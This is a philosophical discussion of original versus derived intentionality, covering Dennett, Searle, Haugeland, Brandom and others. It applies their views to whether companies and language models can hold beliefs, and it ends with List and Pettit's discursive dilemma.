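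Dennett thinks that what the machine's state means on its first day in Panama depends on how the machine got there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct, even if its counter still shows over 1.4 million coins from its use in America. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing. Someone may soon notice that it is useful and put it to work, and from then on the state means "this is a quarter-balboa".

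Searle, Fodor and Dretske can accept all this as a plain case of derived content. Dennett explains in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) that he deliberately chose a mechanism so simple that nobody would argue about what to say of it. Anyone who thinks people are different then has to name the feature that makes them different.

### Jones and the look-alike horses

Dennett imagines that Jones looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. He then imagines a planet exactly like Earth except that it has schmorses, which only a trained biologist with special equipment could distinguish from horses. Someone takes Jones there, and he looks out at a schmorse. He might mistakenly believe he sees a horse, or he might correctly believe, for the first time, that he sees a schmorse. We can't tell which from his words, because the planet's inhabitants call schmorses "horses".

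Many philosophers feel that Jones must really be in one state or the other, or perhaps in neither if the journey has upset his mind badly enough. Dennett says that anyone who finds this view irresistible believes in original intentionality, and he lists Fodor, Searle, Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke as believers. Dennett thinks the rules for interpreting the vending machine also apply to Jones, and that when those rules favour neither reading, no deeper fact about Jones's mind decides between them.

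A more down-to-earth case concerns a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. Visitors show the tribe some acetylene, and they call that glug too. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours either reading, so Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which they mean. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) recalls standing in as a baseball umpire and jerking up his thumb, the signal for "out", while shouting "safe". He could not say which he had meant. He decided in favour of the shout because he was better at speaking than at hand signals, but he thinks anyone else could have made the same judgment.

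These cases make it plausible that some thoughts have no exact content, but they do not show that anyone else supplies the content. A sign that says "Keep off the grass" gets its meaning entirely from people, yet its meaning is clear. The tribe's thoughts about glug may be indefinite even though no outsider gave them their meaning. Dennett treats belief in deeper facts and belief in original intentionality as the same belief, but one can consistently hold that no interpreter gives Jones's thoughts their content and that some of those thoughts are indefinite.

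Jones also differs from the vending machine in an obvious way, since nobody owns him. The machine's state changed its meaning because its new owners had new purposes. For the comparison to work, Dennett needs something that determines what Jones's states mean, as the franchise holder does for the machine.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

Suppose a woman wants to see the year 2401. She can lie unconscious in a capsule that will wake her on time, but the capsule needs power and protection for about four centuries, and she cannot rely on her descendants to provide them. She could build a fixed installation in a well-chosen place, but it could not get out of the way if someone decided to run a motorway through the site. She therefore puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can move. Dennett compares the fixed installation to a plant and the robot to an animal.

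Without her help, the robot must find energy, avoid danger and make new plans when conditions change. Other sleepers may have robots too, so it must estimate when to compete with them and when to cooperate. It will work out subsidiary goals from its main one, and some of these may occupy it for a century. Some may be disastrous, since another robot could persuade it to stop protecting her. It can also monitor its own states and report what it takes them to mean.

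Anyone who holds that no artifact has more than derived intentionality must say the same of this robot. Dennett replies that people are in the robot's position. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines for their genes, which cannot act quickly or intelligently on their own behalf. The genes correspond to the sleeper, and the human body and brain to the robot. People can also adopt goals that do nothing for their genes, as they do when they decide to have no children. The argument comes to this:

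1. If a thing's design exists to serve the interests of something else, the thing has at most derived intentionality, however sophisticated it is.
2. Natural selection designed human beings to preserve their genes.
3. So human beings have at most derived intentionality.

Readers who find the conclusion incredible can reject step 1, but then they can't cite the robot's origin as a reason to deny that it thinks as people do. So either the robot can have all the intentionality there is, or ours is derived as well. Dennett takes the second option and calls human intentionality real but derived. He says a shopping list in someone's head is no more intrinsically about groceries than one on paper.

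Dretske took a middle position, telling Dennett that engineers could in principle build an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality by learning, though not one that had it when it was created. Dennett replied that if learning can give a state its content within one lifetime, natural selection can do the same for inborn states over the history of a species. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. But Dretske already concedes that having a designer does not permanently prevent an artifact from having original intentionality.

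In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed the comparison with survival machines, since the biology behind it was not controversial. Critics can accept the biology and still deny that serving the interests of genes is anything like serving a sleeper's wishes, because genes have no wishes.

### Whether natural selection has purposes to lend

Dennett acknowledges the difficulty that, if talk of what genes want is only a metaphor, real human thoughts would owe their aboutness to something with merely as-if intentionality. He answers that genes benefit from the design, but natural selection produces it. Although natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, it favours features for some effects and not others. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of the rhythm they make. Dennett says that if anything has original intentionality,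 natural selection does.

A frog illustrates how such a history might supply content. Frogs snap at lead pellets as well as flies. If the signal from the frog's eye means "fly", the signal is wrong when a pellet triggers it. If it means "small dark moving thing", the signal is correct and any mistake comes later in the frog's brain. Dennett thinks we can decide whether the signal is in error only by assuming something about what it is *for*. Natural selection determines what the frog's signal is for, as the owners' purposes do for the vending machine.

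Searle replies that natural selection has no purposes. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he credits Darwin with removing purpose from the explanation of how species arise. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, he imagines people who value glorifying God with thumping noises above all else. They would say the heart's function is to thump, and that a noisier heart is a better one. If observers supply every function, the human mind cannot have derived its meaning from evolution.

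Dennett concedes that natural selection can only filter the variations that happen to occur, and that nothing guarantees a good result. He adds that some engineers are dull and habit-bound, and adopt a good solution only if it happens to occur to them, so the difference between engineers and evolution is one of degree. This misses the point of Searle's reply, because even a dull engineer has some idea of what she wants a warning light to indicate, and that idea gives the light its meaning. Dennett himself insists that natural selection represents nothing, so it has no such idea to pass on.

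### Four conclusions in one argument

Adams and Aizawa (2006), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, think that Dennett's 1990 essay appears to argue for four claims:

- Humans lack original intentionality.
- Humans have only derived intentionality.
- There is no distinction between original and derived intentionality.
- There is no such thing as original intentionality.

They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims also fit together badly. If there were no distinction between original and derived intentionality, it would make no sense to say that humans have only the derived kind. Humans could lack original intentionality while something else has it, and this is apparently Dennett's own position when he attributes it to natural selection. If nothing has original intentionality, it is hard to see where derived intentionality comes from.

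Adams and Aizawa also point out that genes use no representations. A person may be born with some representations, but these are not representations *for the genes*. Genes have no thoughts, so human thoughts cannot get their content from genes the way a shopping list gets its content from its writer. Dennett agrees that genes cannot represent anything, so "derived" must mean something weaker when he applies it to people than when he applies it to maps and shopping lists.

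Adams and Aizawa think that even if thoughts derived their content from something else, there would still be underived content somewhere. It might be in language, if meaningful language came first and thoughts took their meaning from it. It might also be in the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which perhaps mean "predator above" or "predator below" without any intention behind them.

According to Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Adams and Aizawa also grant that derived and underived representations do not differ in their content, only in how they get it. Menary concludes that the distinction is not important for cognition. It could still matter for other purposes, just as courts treat stolen money differently from earned money even though both buy the same things. But a critic of corporate agency who accepts this point cannot say that a company's states have an inferior sort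 of content, and has to explain why the source of the content should affect whether the company acts.

### Nanay on what selection explains

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, questions the biology in Dennett's argument. He holds that a computer's intentionality is derived because its programmer's design explains it. For human intentionality to be derived in the same way, natural selection must at least help explain why people have the minds they have.

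The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober denies that selection can explain why an individual has the traits it does. Suppose a useful trait appears in a female animal by mutation. Her brother lacks it and dies young, while she survives and passes it on to her daughter. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and her uncle's death has nothing to do with it. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. That seems right for something as complicated as a brain, because each new mutation modifies what earlier selection has left.

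Nanay does not rely on Sober being right. His other objection is that helping to explain a feature is not enough to make it derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. A programmer's design does more, since the fact that she designed a computer to do a calculation is sufficient to explain why doing it is the computer's *function*. Natural selection does as much for a person's heart only if that heart is of the same type as the ancestral hearts that pumped blood and so spread. Nanay considers three ways of saying what makes them the same type:

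- **Function.** They are all for pumping blood. This is circular, because function is what selection was supposed to explain.
- **Structure.** Fish have a heart with one auricle and amphibians have a heart with two. A malformed heart is still a heart, whatever it looks like.
- **Descent.** Copies of the same genes code for them. But by this standard, an eagle's wing is of the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

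Nanay objects to counting only recent copies. He argues that to say where "recent" begins, we must ask when selection started to favour forelimbs for something new, and that this question already relies on the notion of function.

Nanay's puzzle about biological functions is real, but anyone who uses it to defend the special status of human minds must also reject something many biologists and philosophers take for granted, that selection gives hearts the function of pumping blood. Dennett might also avoid the circle. He could group hearts by their descent and by the historical fact of what past hearts did to help their owners survive, without first assuming that any heart now has a function.

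Nanay may also give designers too much authority over meaning. Dennett denies that inventors have the final word on what their inventions are for. Someone who sets out to make a new kind of alarm clock may produce something useful only as a paperweight. A robot's design may change in response to its surroundings in ways its makers did not foresee and can no longer decipher. Their opinion about what its states mean is then merely evidence. If so, the programmer's intention is not always sufficient to settle what a machine's states mean, even in the case Nanay takes as his model.

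Nanay does not claim to have shown that computers cannot think or that their intentionality differs from ours. He thinks anyone who wants to show that computer and human intentionality are alike must look at how particular systems work. He finds it promising that some systems have acquired impressive capacities without built-in routines.

### If selection is only a causal origin

Searle and Adams and Aizawa have the stronger argument about genes. Natural selection caused people to have minds, but it had no content to pass on to them. Human thoughts are therefore derived in origin but not in content, so they are still original in the sense that matters to the objection. David Papineau uses "original" in much the same sense in *Teleosemantics*. On his definition, a frog's signal could owe its content to natural selection and still have it originally.

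Dennett's robot example shows that a thing can have a designer without borrowing its content from that designer, though it does not show that people have only derived intentionality. Dennett describes a world in which far-sighted engineers secretly helped natural selection along, redesigning organisms in ways that later biologists might be unable to detect. Suppose people discovered that such engineers had improved the brains of human ancestors. Human brains would then be partly artifacts, made by beings with their own purposes. It is hard to believe that everyone's thoughts would turn out to have been borrowed all along. If they would not, the sleeper's purpose in building her robot does not prove that its states mean only what she intended.

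None of this shows that the robot has thoughts. Searle can still object that it lacks consciousness or the causal powers of a brain, and neither objection depends on the robot having a maker.

Dennett's doubt about deeper facts also survives, but it needs separate support. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees with him that natural selection matters to what thoughts are about, but rejects the idea that their content is always somewhat open to interpretation. What selection favoured is a historical fact, even when the evidence for it is poor. Selection may pull a trait in two directions, as with the peacock's tail, a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. A sense organ under similar pressures might carry an ambiguous signal. It may also be vague whether the frog's signal is about flies or food, but it does not mean "shadow on the retina", because frogs got no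 nourishment from shadows. Millikan thinks such uncertainties are local. Dennett, following Quine, thinks interpretation is holistic: what one belief means depends on what the others mean, so doubt about one can spread to the rest. If Millikan is right, there may be no answer about Jones and the schmorse, while nearly all his thoughts at home have a definite content.

### A company has designers but no genes

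A company's founders, lawyers and consultants design its procedures, usually to make money for its owners. If having a designer does not rule out the robot's having beliefs, a critic cannot dismiss a company's beliefs merely because people set it up for their own ends.

The comparison with the robot supports the case for corporate agency less than it seems to, though. The sleeper is unconscious for four centuries, so she cannot interpret the robot's states while it acts on them. A company's directors are awake to read its records, change its rules and put old procedures to new uses, much as the franchise holder did with the vending machine.

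Suppose a charity buys Mara and Tom's bakery to give bread to people who cannot afford it, and keeps the routine that orders more rye flour whenever the shelves empty early. Before the sale, an extra order was a mistake if the shelves had emptied only because the staff were giving loaves away, since no more customers wanted to buy rye bread. Under the charity, the same order in the same circumstances is correct. As in Panama, the routine is unchanged, and what counts as its error depends on what people now use it for. This looks like derived content. A defender of corporate belief can still reply, as Schwitzgebel did about the United States, that the people who supply the content are parts of the system, not outside users, but that reply is no stronger here than it was there.

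Natural selection does not support the case for corporate intentionality either. In a passage that Millikan quotes, Dennett compares a person with "the British Empire, or the CIA, or IBM". He says we can confirm that such a body had culpable motives by finding the right pattern of beliefs and intentions among its members, and can confirm what a person believes in roughly the same way, by looking at the parts of the brain. Millikan objects that natural selection designed a person's rationality but surely not the CIA's, if the CIA is rational at all. On her view, that history gives us reason to expect that definite principles determine what a person's thoughts are about. A company would need some other history that gave us the same reason.

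If content depends on history, a routine that outlasted its rivals without anyone choosing it might have content that no one gave it. Over the years a bakery could use several ordering rules and end up with the one that wastes the least bread, though nobody ever worked out why it was better. But if a manager kept the rule because she saw that it tracked demand, she selected it for that job, just as the franchise holder selected the coin detector. Dennett suspects that nothing in an organism's design reliably shows whether a breeder or natural selection produced it, and it may be just as hard to tell whether someone chose an office procedure or it simply survived.

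## Haugeland and Brandom on communities as the source of meaning

Unlike Dennett, Haugeland kept the contrast between original and derived meaning. In Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview published in 2006, he explains that he introduced the two terms to make explicit an assumption most philosophers had taken for granted, that only mental states have original intentionality. He wanted to ask whether this was defensible and to look for alternatives. At different times he thought that original meaning might depend on how a thing's symbols behave, on whether the thing cares about anything, on the norms of a community, or on taking responsibility for getting things right.

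### A code that makes sense

In his 1981 essay, Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings of digits and arithmetical signs, such as "=5=1÷", which are gibberish when read normally. But the machine's fifteen symbols might be in code, and there are over a trillion ways to reassign their meanings. In one code, the string means 9 ÷ 9 = 8, and the machine's other strings are also false. In another, it means 1 + 1 = 2, the string "84-1×5=" means 8 − 4 = 3 + 1, and all the other strings are true as well.

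Nothing in the shapes of the symbols favours the second code, but Haugeland thinks it is not arbitrary, because it lets people use what they know about numbers to predict what the machine will print. If a string begins "7401", the code turns this into "9 − 6 =", so the next symbol should be the one for three. People cannot use a code that yields only random falsehoods to predict anything, and he does not consider such a code an interpretation.

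Outside arithmetic, Haugeland requires more than true output: the system as a whole must make sense. It should draw obvious conclusions and remove contradictions. Its reports should fit its surroundings, so a symbol that appears whenever a rabbit runs past cannot sensibly mean that there is a flaming giraffe. If someone asks it for the capital of Illinois, even the wrong answer "Chicago" makes more sense than a true statement about sums.

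These conditions limit what an observer can read into a system but do not show that the meaning belongs to the system. A tide table printed in code gets its meaning from whoever compiled it, yet it would pass a similar test because, decoded with the right key, its entries are true and let a reader predict the next one.

In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), Haugeland suggests that the printed table lacks active symbols. Printed symbols do nothing until a reader uses them, whereas a computer's symbols affect one another in ways that make sense given what they mean. This distinguishes the computer from the table, but a pocket calculator's symbols are active too, and few people think the calculator has thoughts about numbers.

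In 1981, Haugeland had already distinguished two ways of arguing that computers are missing something. One can call the computer a "hollow shell", which lacks consciousness, original intentionality or caring however well it behaves, or a "poor substitute", which will never even behave as if it understood. He compared the first argument to complaining that a drink made from coal tar would not be wine whatever it tasted like, and the second to complaining that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine. He thought the second kind of argument more likely to succeed against computers, but said the results were not in yet.

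### Computers that don't give a damn

Some of the results are now in. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, goes back to Haugeland's 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language" and asks how language models measure up to it. The essay describes four ways in which making sense of something depends on a larger whole:

- A chess move makes sense only in the light of the rules and the earlier moves.
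- In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", common sense tells a reader that the raincoat was wet, since people leave wet coats where they can drip.
- In a detective story, the plot as a whole determines which words need careful attention.
- Stories about guilt, folly or achievement make sense to a reader who cares about who he or she is over a whole life. Haugeland says that "only such a being can read", and that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn".

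Lemelin thinks current language models meet the first three conditions. He reports that ChatGPT identifies the raincoat as the wet item and explains why the other reading would be confusing. If he is right, the poor-substitute argument fails for tests of this kind, and the case against machines depends on the fourth condition.

Lemelin argues that caring is not an extra ability that engineers could add to the others. He draws on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who most influenced Haugeland, and holds that a person's history, current concerns and plans together shape how they understand anything. A biologist who studies cell division has to respect both what she observes and the standards of her field. Doing so matters to her because of who she takes herself to be, and Lemelin thinks that without such concern there would be no cells for her to have views about, only arbitrary boundaries.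 He concludes that if language models do not care in this way, their processing of text is not reading.

Haugeland gives more reason to think that understanding requires caring than to think that no language model could care. He wrote only that machines lacked a personality "at present". In 1981, he also imagined a robot that seemed sympathetic, ambitious, embarrassed or offended on the right occasions. He said it would be very hard to dismiss as an unfeeling hunk of metal without some further test for the right inner quality, and he did not offer one. A language model's statement that it is offended is weak evidence that it cares, because it can write the same for any character in a story. Repeatedly giving something up for the sake of what it claimed to value would be better evidence.

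The fourth condition is also more convincing for some texts than for others. Someone who had never cared about their own reputation would struggle to see why a character in a novel burns a letter, but it is less clear that they would fail to understand "The oven is at 200 degrees".

### Taking responsibility for getting things right

Haugeland's later work connects meaning with error. In the interview with Pagondiotis, he says that asking how anything can be about anything ultimately means asking how one can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on the things themselves. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical discussion of his book *Having Thought* (1998), describes his answer in terms of two kinds of skill. Mundane skills let one recognize and handle things, such as seeing that a chess piece has moved diagonally. Constitutive skills let one tell whether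 what one has recognized fits the standards for things of that kind, such as knowing that a rook cannot move diagonally.

Suppose a walker takes a distant animal for a deer, then gets closer and takes it for a cow. If she had only mundane skills, there would be no reason to call the first judgment a mistake, since her word "deer" might mean "deer or distant cow". The judgments conflict only because she also holds that deer do not turn into cows. She must be committed to this standard, because if she dropped it whenever her observations clashed, none of her judgments could count as a mistake. Given the standard, once she has seen the animal's udder and heard it moo, her later judgments "gang up on" the first, as Haugeland puts it.

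"Authentic Intentionality" (2002) develops this idea of commitment, and Haugeland illustrates it in the interview with an account of science. A theory rules out some imaginable results, so experiments can conflict with it. A scientist must care about such conflicts, and Haugeland calls this care ordinary responsibility. When great effort fails to resolve a conflict, scientists need a deeper responsibility, which is to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory and the way of working that goes with it. He believes that at least some people must sometimes be capable of this for there to be the kind of original intentionality that, as far as we know, only humans have.

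Haugeland and Pagondiotis also discuss computers, and Haugeland is "quite confident" that they cannot take responsibility. He says that people can choose whether to follow a rule, but a computer cannot refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. One might reply that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls that idea "absurd, and even vile", but calling it that does not support his view.

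Haugeland's own 1981 essay suggests a better reply on behalf of machines. He points out that one physical object can be many different machines at different levels of description, and that a machine can infallibly follow fallible rules. A chess computer may execute its program perfectly and still play badly. Similarly, a person's neurons must fire when the chemistry is right, yet the person can refuse an order. So a machine that cannot disobey at the lowest level might still be able to reject an instruction at the level where it gives and weighs reasons.

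*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* raises a different problem, which is that Haugeland makes the standards themselves immune to error, because he holds that changing them changes the game. Suppose that everything people have ever called a cat turned out to be a robot. On his view, there would never have been any cats. It seems more natural to say that cats exist and that people were wrong to think they were animals. Belief is a worse case for Haugeland because he treats rationality as the standard for having beliefs. If this standard works like the rules of chess, an irrational set of beliefs is as impossible as a legal diagonal move by a rook, yet nearly everyone has some inconsistent beliefs.

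The remedy is to treat the standards as fallible too. People must still hold them firmly enough for observations to clash with them, but can discover that a standard was false. This also makes Haugeland's test fairer to companies and machines, whose records are no more consistent than people's beliefs.

### A community of conformists

Twenty years before "Authentic Intentionality", Haugeland looked for the source of meaning in society. "Heidegger on Being a Person" (1982) describes creatures who, without needing language, copy one another and discourage anyone who behaves differently. Over time their behaviour settles into shared patterns, so that a certain kind of stick is for digging and a certain place is for sleeping. Haugeland counts patterns maintained in this way as norms. Tools and words get their roles from norms about what to do with them. Even being a person is partly a role of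 this kind, because a person is a unit that the community holds to account for its past actions.

In "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), Haugeland compares theories of intentionality to baseball positions. Neo-Cartesians, at first base, start from representations inside the head. Neo-behaviourists, at second, start from patterns in a creature's dealings with its surroundings, and neo-pragmatists, at third, start from social practices. The classification has remained in use. *Dennett's Strategy for Naturalizing Intentionality* (2015) uses it to defend Dennett, whom it puts at second base, against objections that include circularity, and argues that his position has advantages over the other two.

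Neo-pragmatists hold that a word gets its meaning from its role in a community's practices. Those practices don't need an outsider to interpret them, so meaning originates there. On this view, individuals have beliefs with content because they take part in those practices.

### Keeping score in a conversation

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) contains the most detailed version of this view. Brandom holds that the content of a claim is its role in giving and asking for reasons, that is, what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out. He describes conversation as a game in which each player keeps score of the others' commitments and entitlements. A speaker is *committed* to whatever she has claimed and to what follows from it. She is *entitled* to a commitment if she has the right to it, usually because she could give good reasons for it.

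Suppose Mara points to a sack in the bakery and tells Tom, "That's rye flour." Tom counts her as committed to its being rye. He also counts her as committed to its containing gluten, because rye does, even if she has never thought about it. He treats her as entitled to her claim, since people normally accept such remarks until they have a reason to challenge them.

Tom then says the mill mixed up its labels last week. This is a commitment of his own, which Mara may question. When she admits that she has only read the label, Tom still counts her as committed to her claim but no longer as entitled to it. She opens the sack, examines the flour and says it has the colour and smell of rye. Tom accepts this and restores her entitlement. He may now repeat the claim to a customer, and if the customer challenges him, he can refer the question to Mara.

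| Stage of the conversation | Mara's commitment, on Tom's score | Her entitlement, on Tom's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mara says that the flour is rye | Yes | Yes, by default |
| Tom mentions the mixed-up labels, and Mara has only read the label | Yes | No |
| Mara examines the flour | Yes | Yes, for a new reason |

Mara also keeps a score, which may differ from Tom's, and there is no official scorer to decide between them. If she thinks he is wrong about the labels, then on her score she never lost her entitlement.

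Brandom also uses the two statuses to define incompatibility. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Someone who says that a sack contains rye and that it contains no gluten is committed to both claims and entitled to neither.

The theory explains why reliable responses are not enough for belief. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it cannot treat the remark as a reason for anything or as ruling out that the thing is green. The sounds have no role in its reasoning, so they express no belief of its own.

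### When everyone is wrong

By 1998 Haugeland had come to think that social norms could not be the only source of meaning. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes his complaint that any account of objectivity has a "fatal flaw" if it leaves no room for everyone to be consistently wrong about something. An account of greetings does not need that room, because if everyone in a village greets strangers by bowing, then bowing is the greeting. But everyone in the village could be wrong in thinking that a sack of wheat flour is rye.

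Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, explains that Haugeland found biological rules inadequate for the same purpose. One of his examples is a species of bird that has evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, most of which are poisonous. If a healthy bird avoids a harmless yellow butterfly, its detector has worked as it should. Haugeland sees no grounds for also saying that the bird mistook this butterfly for a poisonous one. Biology provides a standard for working properly and society provides one for behaving properly, but he thinks telling the truth requires more than either.

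Brandom can reply that on his theory the community never issues a verdict. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what others are committed to from what the scorekeeper takes to be true. Tom can therefore say that Mara, the mill and every baker in town take the sack for rye and that all of them are wrong. He can also say that his own opinion last week was wrong. Every scorekeeper can make sense of the thought that everyone is mistaken, although no scorekeeper's view settles what is true.

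This explains how people can *have the idea* that everyone is wrong, but Haugeland wants to know how the flour itself can show it. Brandom's game includes observation and action, so the way a loaf rises may surprise Tom. But whether the surprise counts against his opinion still depends on what he is willing to revise. Haugeland's idea of commitment to standards fills this gap, because a committed scorekeeper does not explain the surprise away just to keep his score consistent.

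### The regress objection

If Mara's claim has content because Tom treats it as correct or incorrect, something must also give content to Tom's treatment. To treat her claim this way, he seems to need a thought about it. If that thought gets its content from how a third person treats Tom, the third person's treatment needs a fourth person, and the regress never ends. If it gets its content from Mara, the explanation is circular, because her claim was supposed to get its content from Tom.

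Brandom's answer comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. If doing something correctly always required following an explicit rule, applying that rule correctly would require another rule, and so on without end. So there must be norms in what people do before anyone states them. Brandom imagines a community in which people may enter a hut only if they show a leaf from a certain kind of tree, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. They treat the intruder's act as incorrect by hitting him, which they can do without thinking "He has broken a rule" and without anyone interpreting the blow.

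But suppose they beat a man who did have the right leaf, because they failed to see it. Either their beatings determine what is correct, and he was in the wrong, or the beating was a mistake, and a further norm applies to beatings. Brandom accepts the second option and says that there are norms all the way down. People's attitudes create norms, but those attitudes can also be correct or incorrect, and he does not try to explain correctness in terms that leave it out. Haugeland's 1982 account of conformists is meant to explain it in that way, since copying and scowling are just things that the creatures tend to do. But on that account, whatever they all tend to do is correct.

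Mutual dependence can be harmless. The stones of an arch hold one another up, and Tom's and Mara's attitudes might give one another content in a similar way. But builders need scaffolding to put up an arch, and the community view similarly needs an account of how creatures without any contentful states first came to hold each other to anything. The regress is therefore a more serious problem for the view as an account of how meaning began than as an account of what meaning consists in once people are talking.

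### Searle's order of explanation

Searle works in the opposite order, from individual minds to language and institutions. He could say of Brandom's hut that the people with sticks see the intruder, notice that he has no leaf and want him out. These states are about the man and the leaf, and the norm depends on them. Language learning seems to support Searle. A child who learns the word "dog" from her mother must already be able to notice the dog and see that her mother is looking at it. Likewise, the first people to speak must already have had thoughts to express.

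Brandom can reply that noticing a leaf is not the same as believing that it is a leaf. Iron responds to damp by rusting, but it does not believe that anything is damp. He holds that believing something requires grasping it as a reason for other things, and that animals without language have beliefs only in a secondary sense, which depends on how language users interpret them.

That is hard to accept about a dog that digs in the spot where it buried a bone yesterday. The dog would find the bone even if there were no people to describe it as believing anything. Searle therefore seems right that some aboutness existed before any community of speakers, although this doesn't support his further claim that aboutness requires consciousness. He also avoids the regress only by stopping at conscious individuals, without explaining how their states get content.

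The community view is more plausible for a belief such as that an insurance claim is invalid because the policy lapsed in March. No dog believes this, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a social practice of making assertions and giving reasons for them. Most beliefs that people ascribe to companies, about debts, demand or liability, are of this kind. A reader who agrees with Searle that dogs have beliefs without any such practice may therefore still have reason to apply Brandom's account to companies.

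### Communities of speakers and firms that think

On the community view, what Mara believes depends partly on how others treat what she says. This doesn't make her beliefs derived, because she also helps determine what Tom's claims mean, and no one outside their community interprets them both. A map doesn't help determine what maps mean. So the community view distinguishes participants in a practice from the things they use in it, rather than minds from artifacts. On this view, if acting requires original intentionality, only participants can act.

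The claim that meaning arises in communities does not imply that groups think, or that a particular firm does. French speakers together give the word "farine" its meaning, but they do not, as a body, believe that there is flour in the cupboard. The two ideas are easy to confuse because someone who holds that meaning arises in communities may say that the community has original intentionality. This means that content originates in the community's practice, not that the community is a further believer alongside its members.

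A firm can itself be a small community, which complicates matters. Suppose the bakery's staff call any loaf left over from the day before a "Tuesday". Their usage gives the word a meaning, but it doesn't settle whether the bakery itself believes that there are six Tuesdays on the shelf. To believe this in Brandom's sense, the bakery would have to be a player in the game, with commitments of its own, and not just the place where its staff play.

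### What a company would have to do

A company can make many of the moves in Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons. Suppose the bakery tells the mill that its last delivery was two sacks short. The mill asks for evidence, the bakery sends the signed delivery note, and the mill refunds the money. The mill has kept score on the bakery, and the bakery has defended its entitlement to the claim. The bakery's score is also separate from Mara's. She may privately suspect that an employee stole the sacks, but the bakery remains committed to its claim until someone withdraws it on the bakery's behalf.

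Brandom also holds that a person can make a commitment without a matching inner state. In his example, recruits took "the queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer. Accepting the coin counted as joining the army, whatever the recruit thought he was doing, because others could then punish him for desertion.

A full participant must also keep score on others. When the mill contradicts itself, Tom is the person at the bakery who has to notice and stop relying on what it says. Ludwig would say that Tom, acting in his role, is the only scorekeeper there. A defender of corporate belief needs to show that the bakery's people, files and procedures can work together to keep a score that differs from the score any one of them keeps.

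Haugeland's later view instead requires taking responsibility. The bakery's minutes and its ordering routine conflict over the demand for rye bread, and no one has noticed. A company that took ordinary responsibility would have some way of finding the conflict and would treat it as a fault to correct. A regular audit could do this. To take the deeper kind of responsibility, the company would have to be able to conclude that its whole forecasting method was worthless and give it up, as firms sometimes do.

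It is less clear that the company would meet Haugeland's test of giving a damn. Mara may worry about the forecasts, but the audit procedure does not. If an organization can care about accuracy by reliably making sacrifices for it, a company could pass the test. If caring has to be felt, only the company's people can care, and the test comes close to Searle's requirement of consciousness.

### What a machine would have to do

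Suppose the bakery's website uses a language model to answer questions, and the model tells a customer that the rye loaf contains no wheat. She asks how it knows, and it cites the recipe. She replies that the label lists wheat flour, and it withdraws the claim. In this conversation, the model has responded much as Brandom's players do. But if the customer has eaten the bread and fallen ill, she will complain to the bakery, and the bakery will correct or replace the model. People have added the claim to the bakery's score, as they would a statement in one of its leaflets.

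On Brandom's view, whether a machine has commitments depends partly on how people treat it. If customers and courts began to hold the model itself to what it said, it might become a participant without any change in its workings, much as the coin detector's state changed its meaning in Panama. Brandom can limit this result, because treating a parrot as a speaker would not enable it to give reasons. The model would also need abilities that match its status, such as being able to keep track next month of what it claims today.

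Haugeland puts less weight on how people treat the machine. He requires it to hold standards of its own, notice when its findings conflict with them, and refuse to resolve the conflict just to please the person it is talking to. A model that abandons a correct statement as soon as a customer objects lacks even ordinary responsibility. Experimenters can test for this failure, but no amount of good behaviour would satisfy a critic who calls the machine a hollow shell.

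## Group judgments that no member shares

A company that kept score in Brandom's sense would need commitments that differ from those of the people who work for it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show how a group that votes but also tries to be consistent can end up with such commitments. They start from an observation by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager that a panel of judges can reach opposite verdicts on one case, depending on whether it votes on the verdict or on the legal issues that decide it. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the general theory of how groups combine their members' judgments to this "doctrinal paradox" and its wider version, the discursive dilemma.

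### Three workers and a pay rise

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a company whose employees own it. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a device that guards against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Suppose that three workers, Asha, Bruno and Carol, hold these opinions:

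| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the loss bearable? | Should we give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bruno | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carol | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the workers vote directly on the sacrifice, they reject it unanimously. But the chair might instead have them vote on each of the three requirements and then draw the conclusion from the results. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the group endorses a sacrifice that every member opposes.

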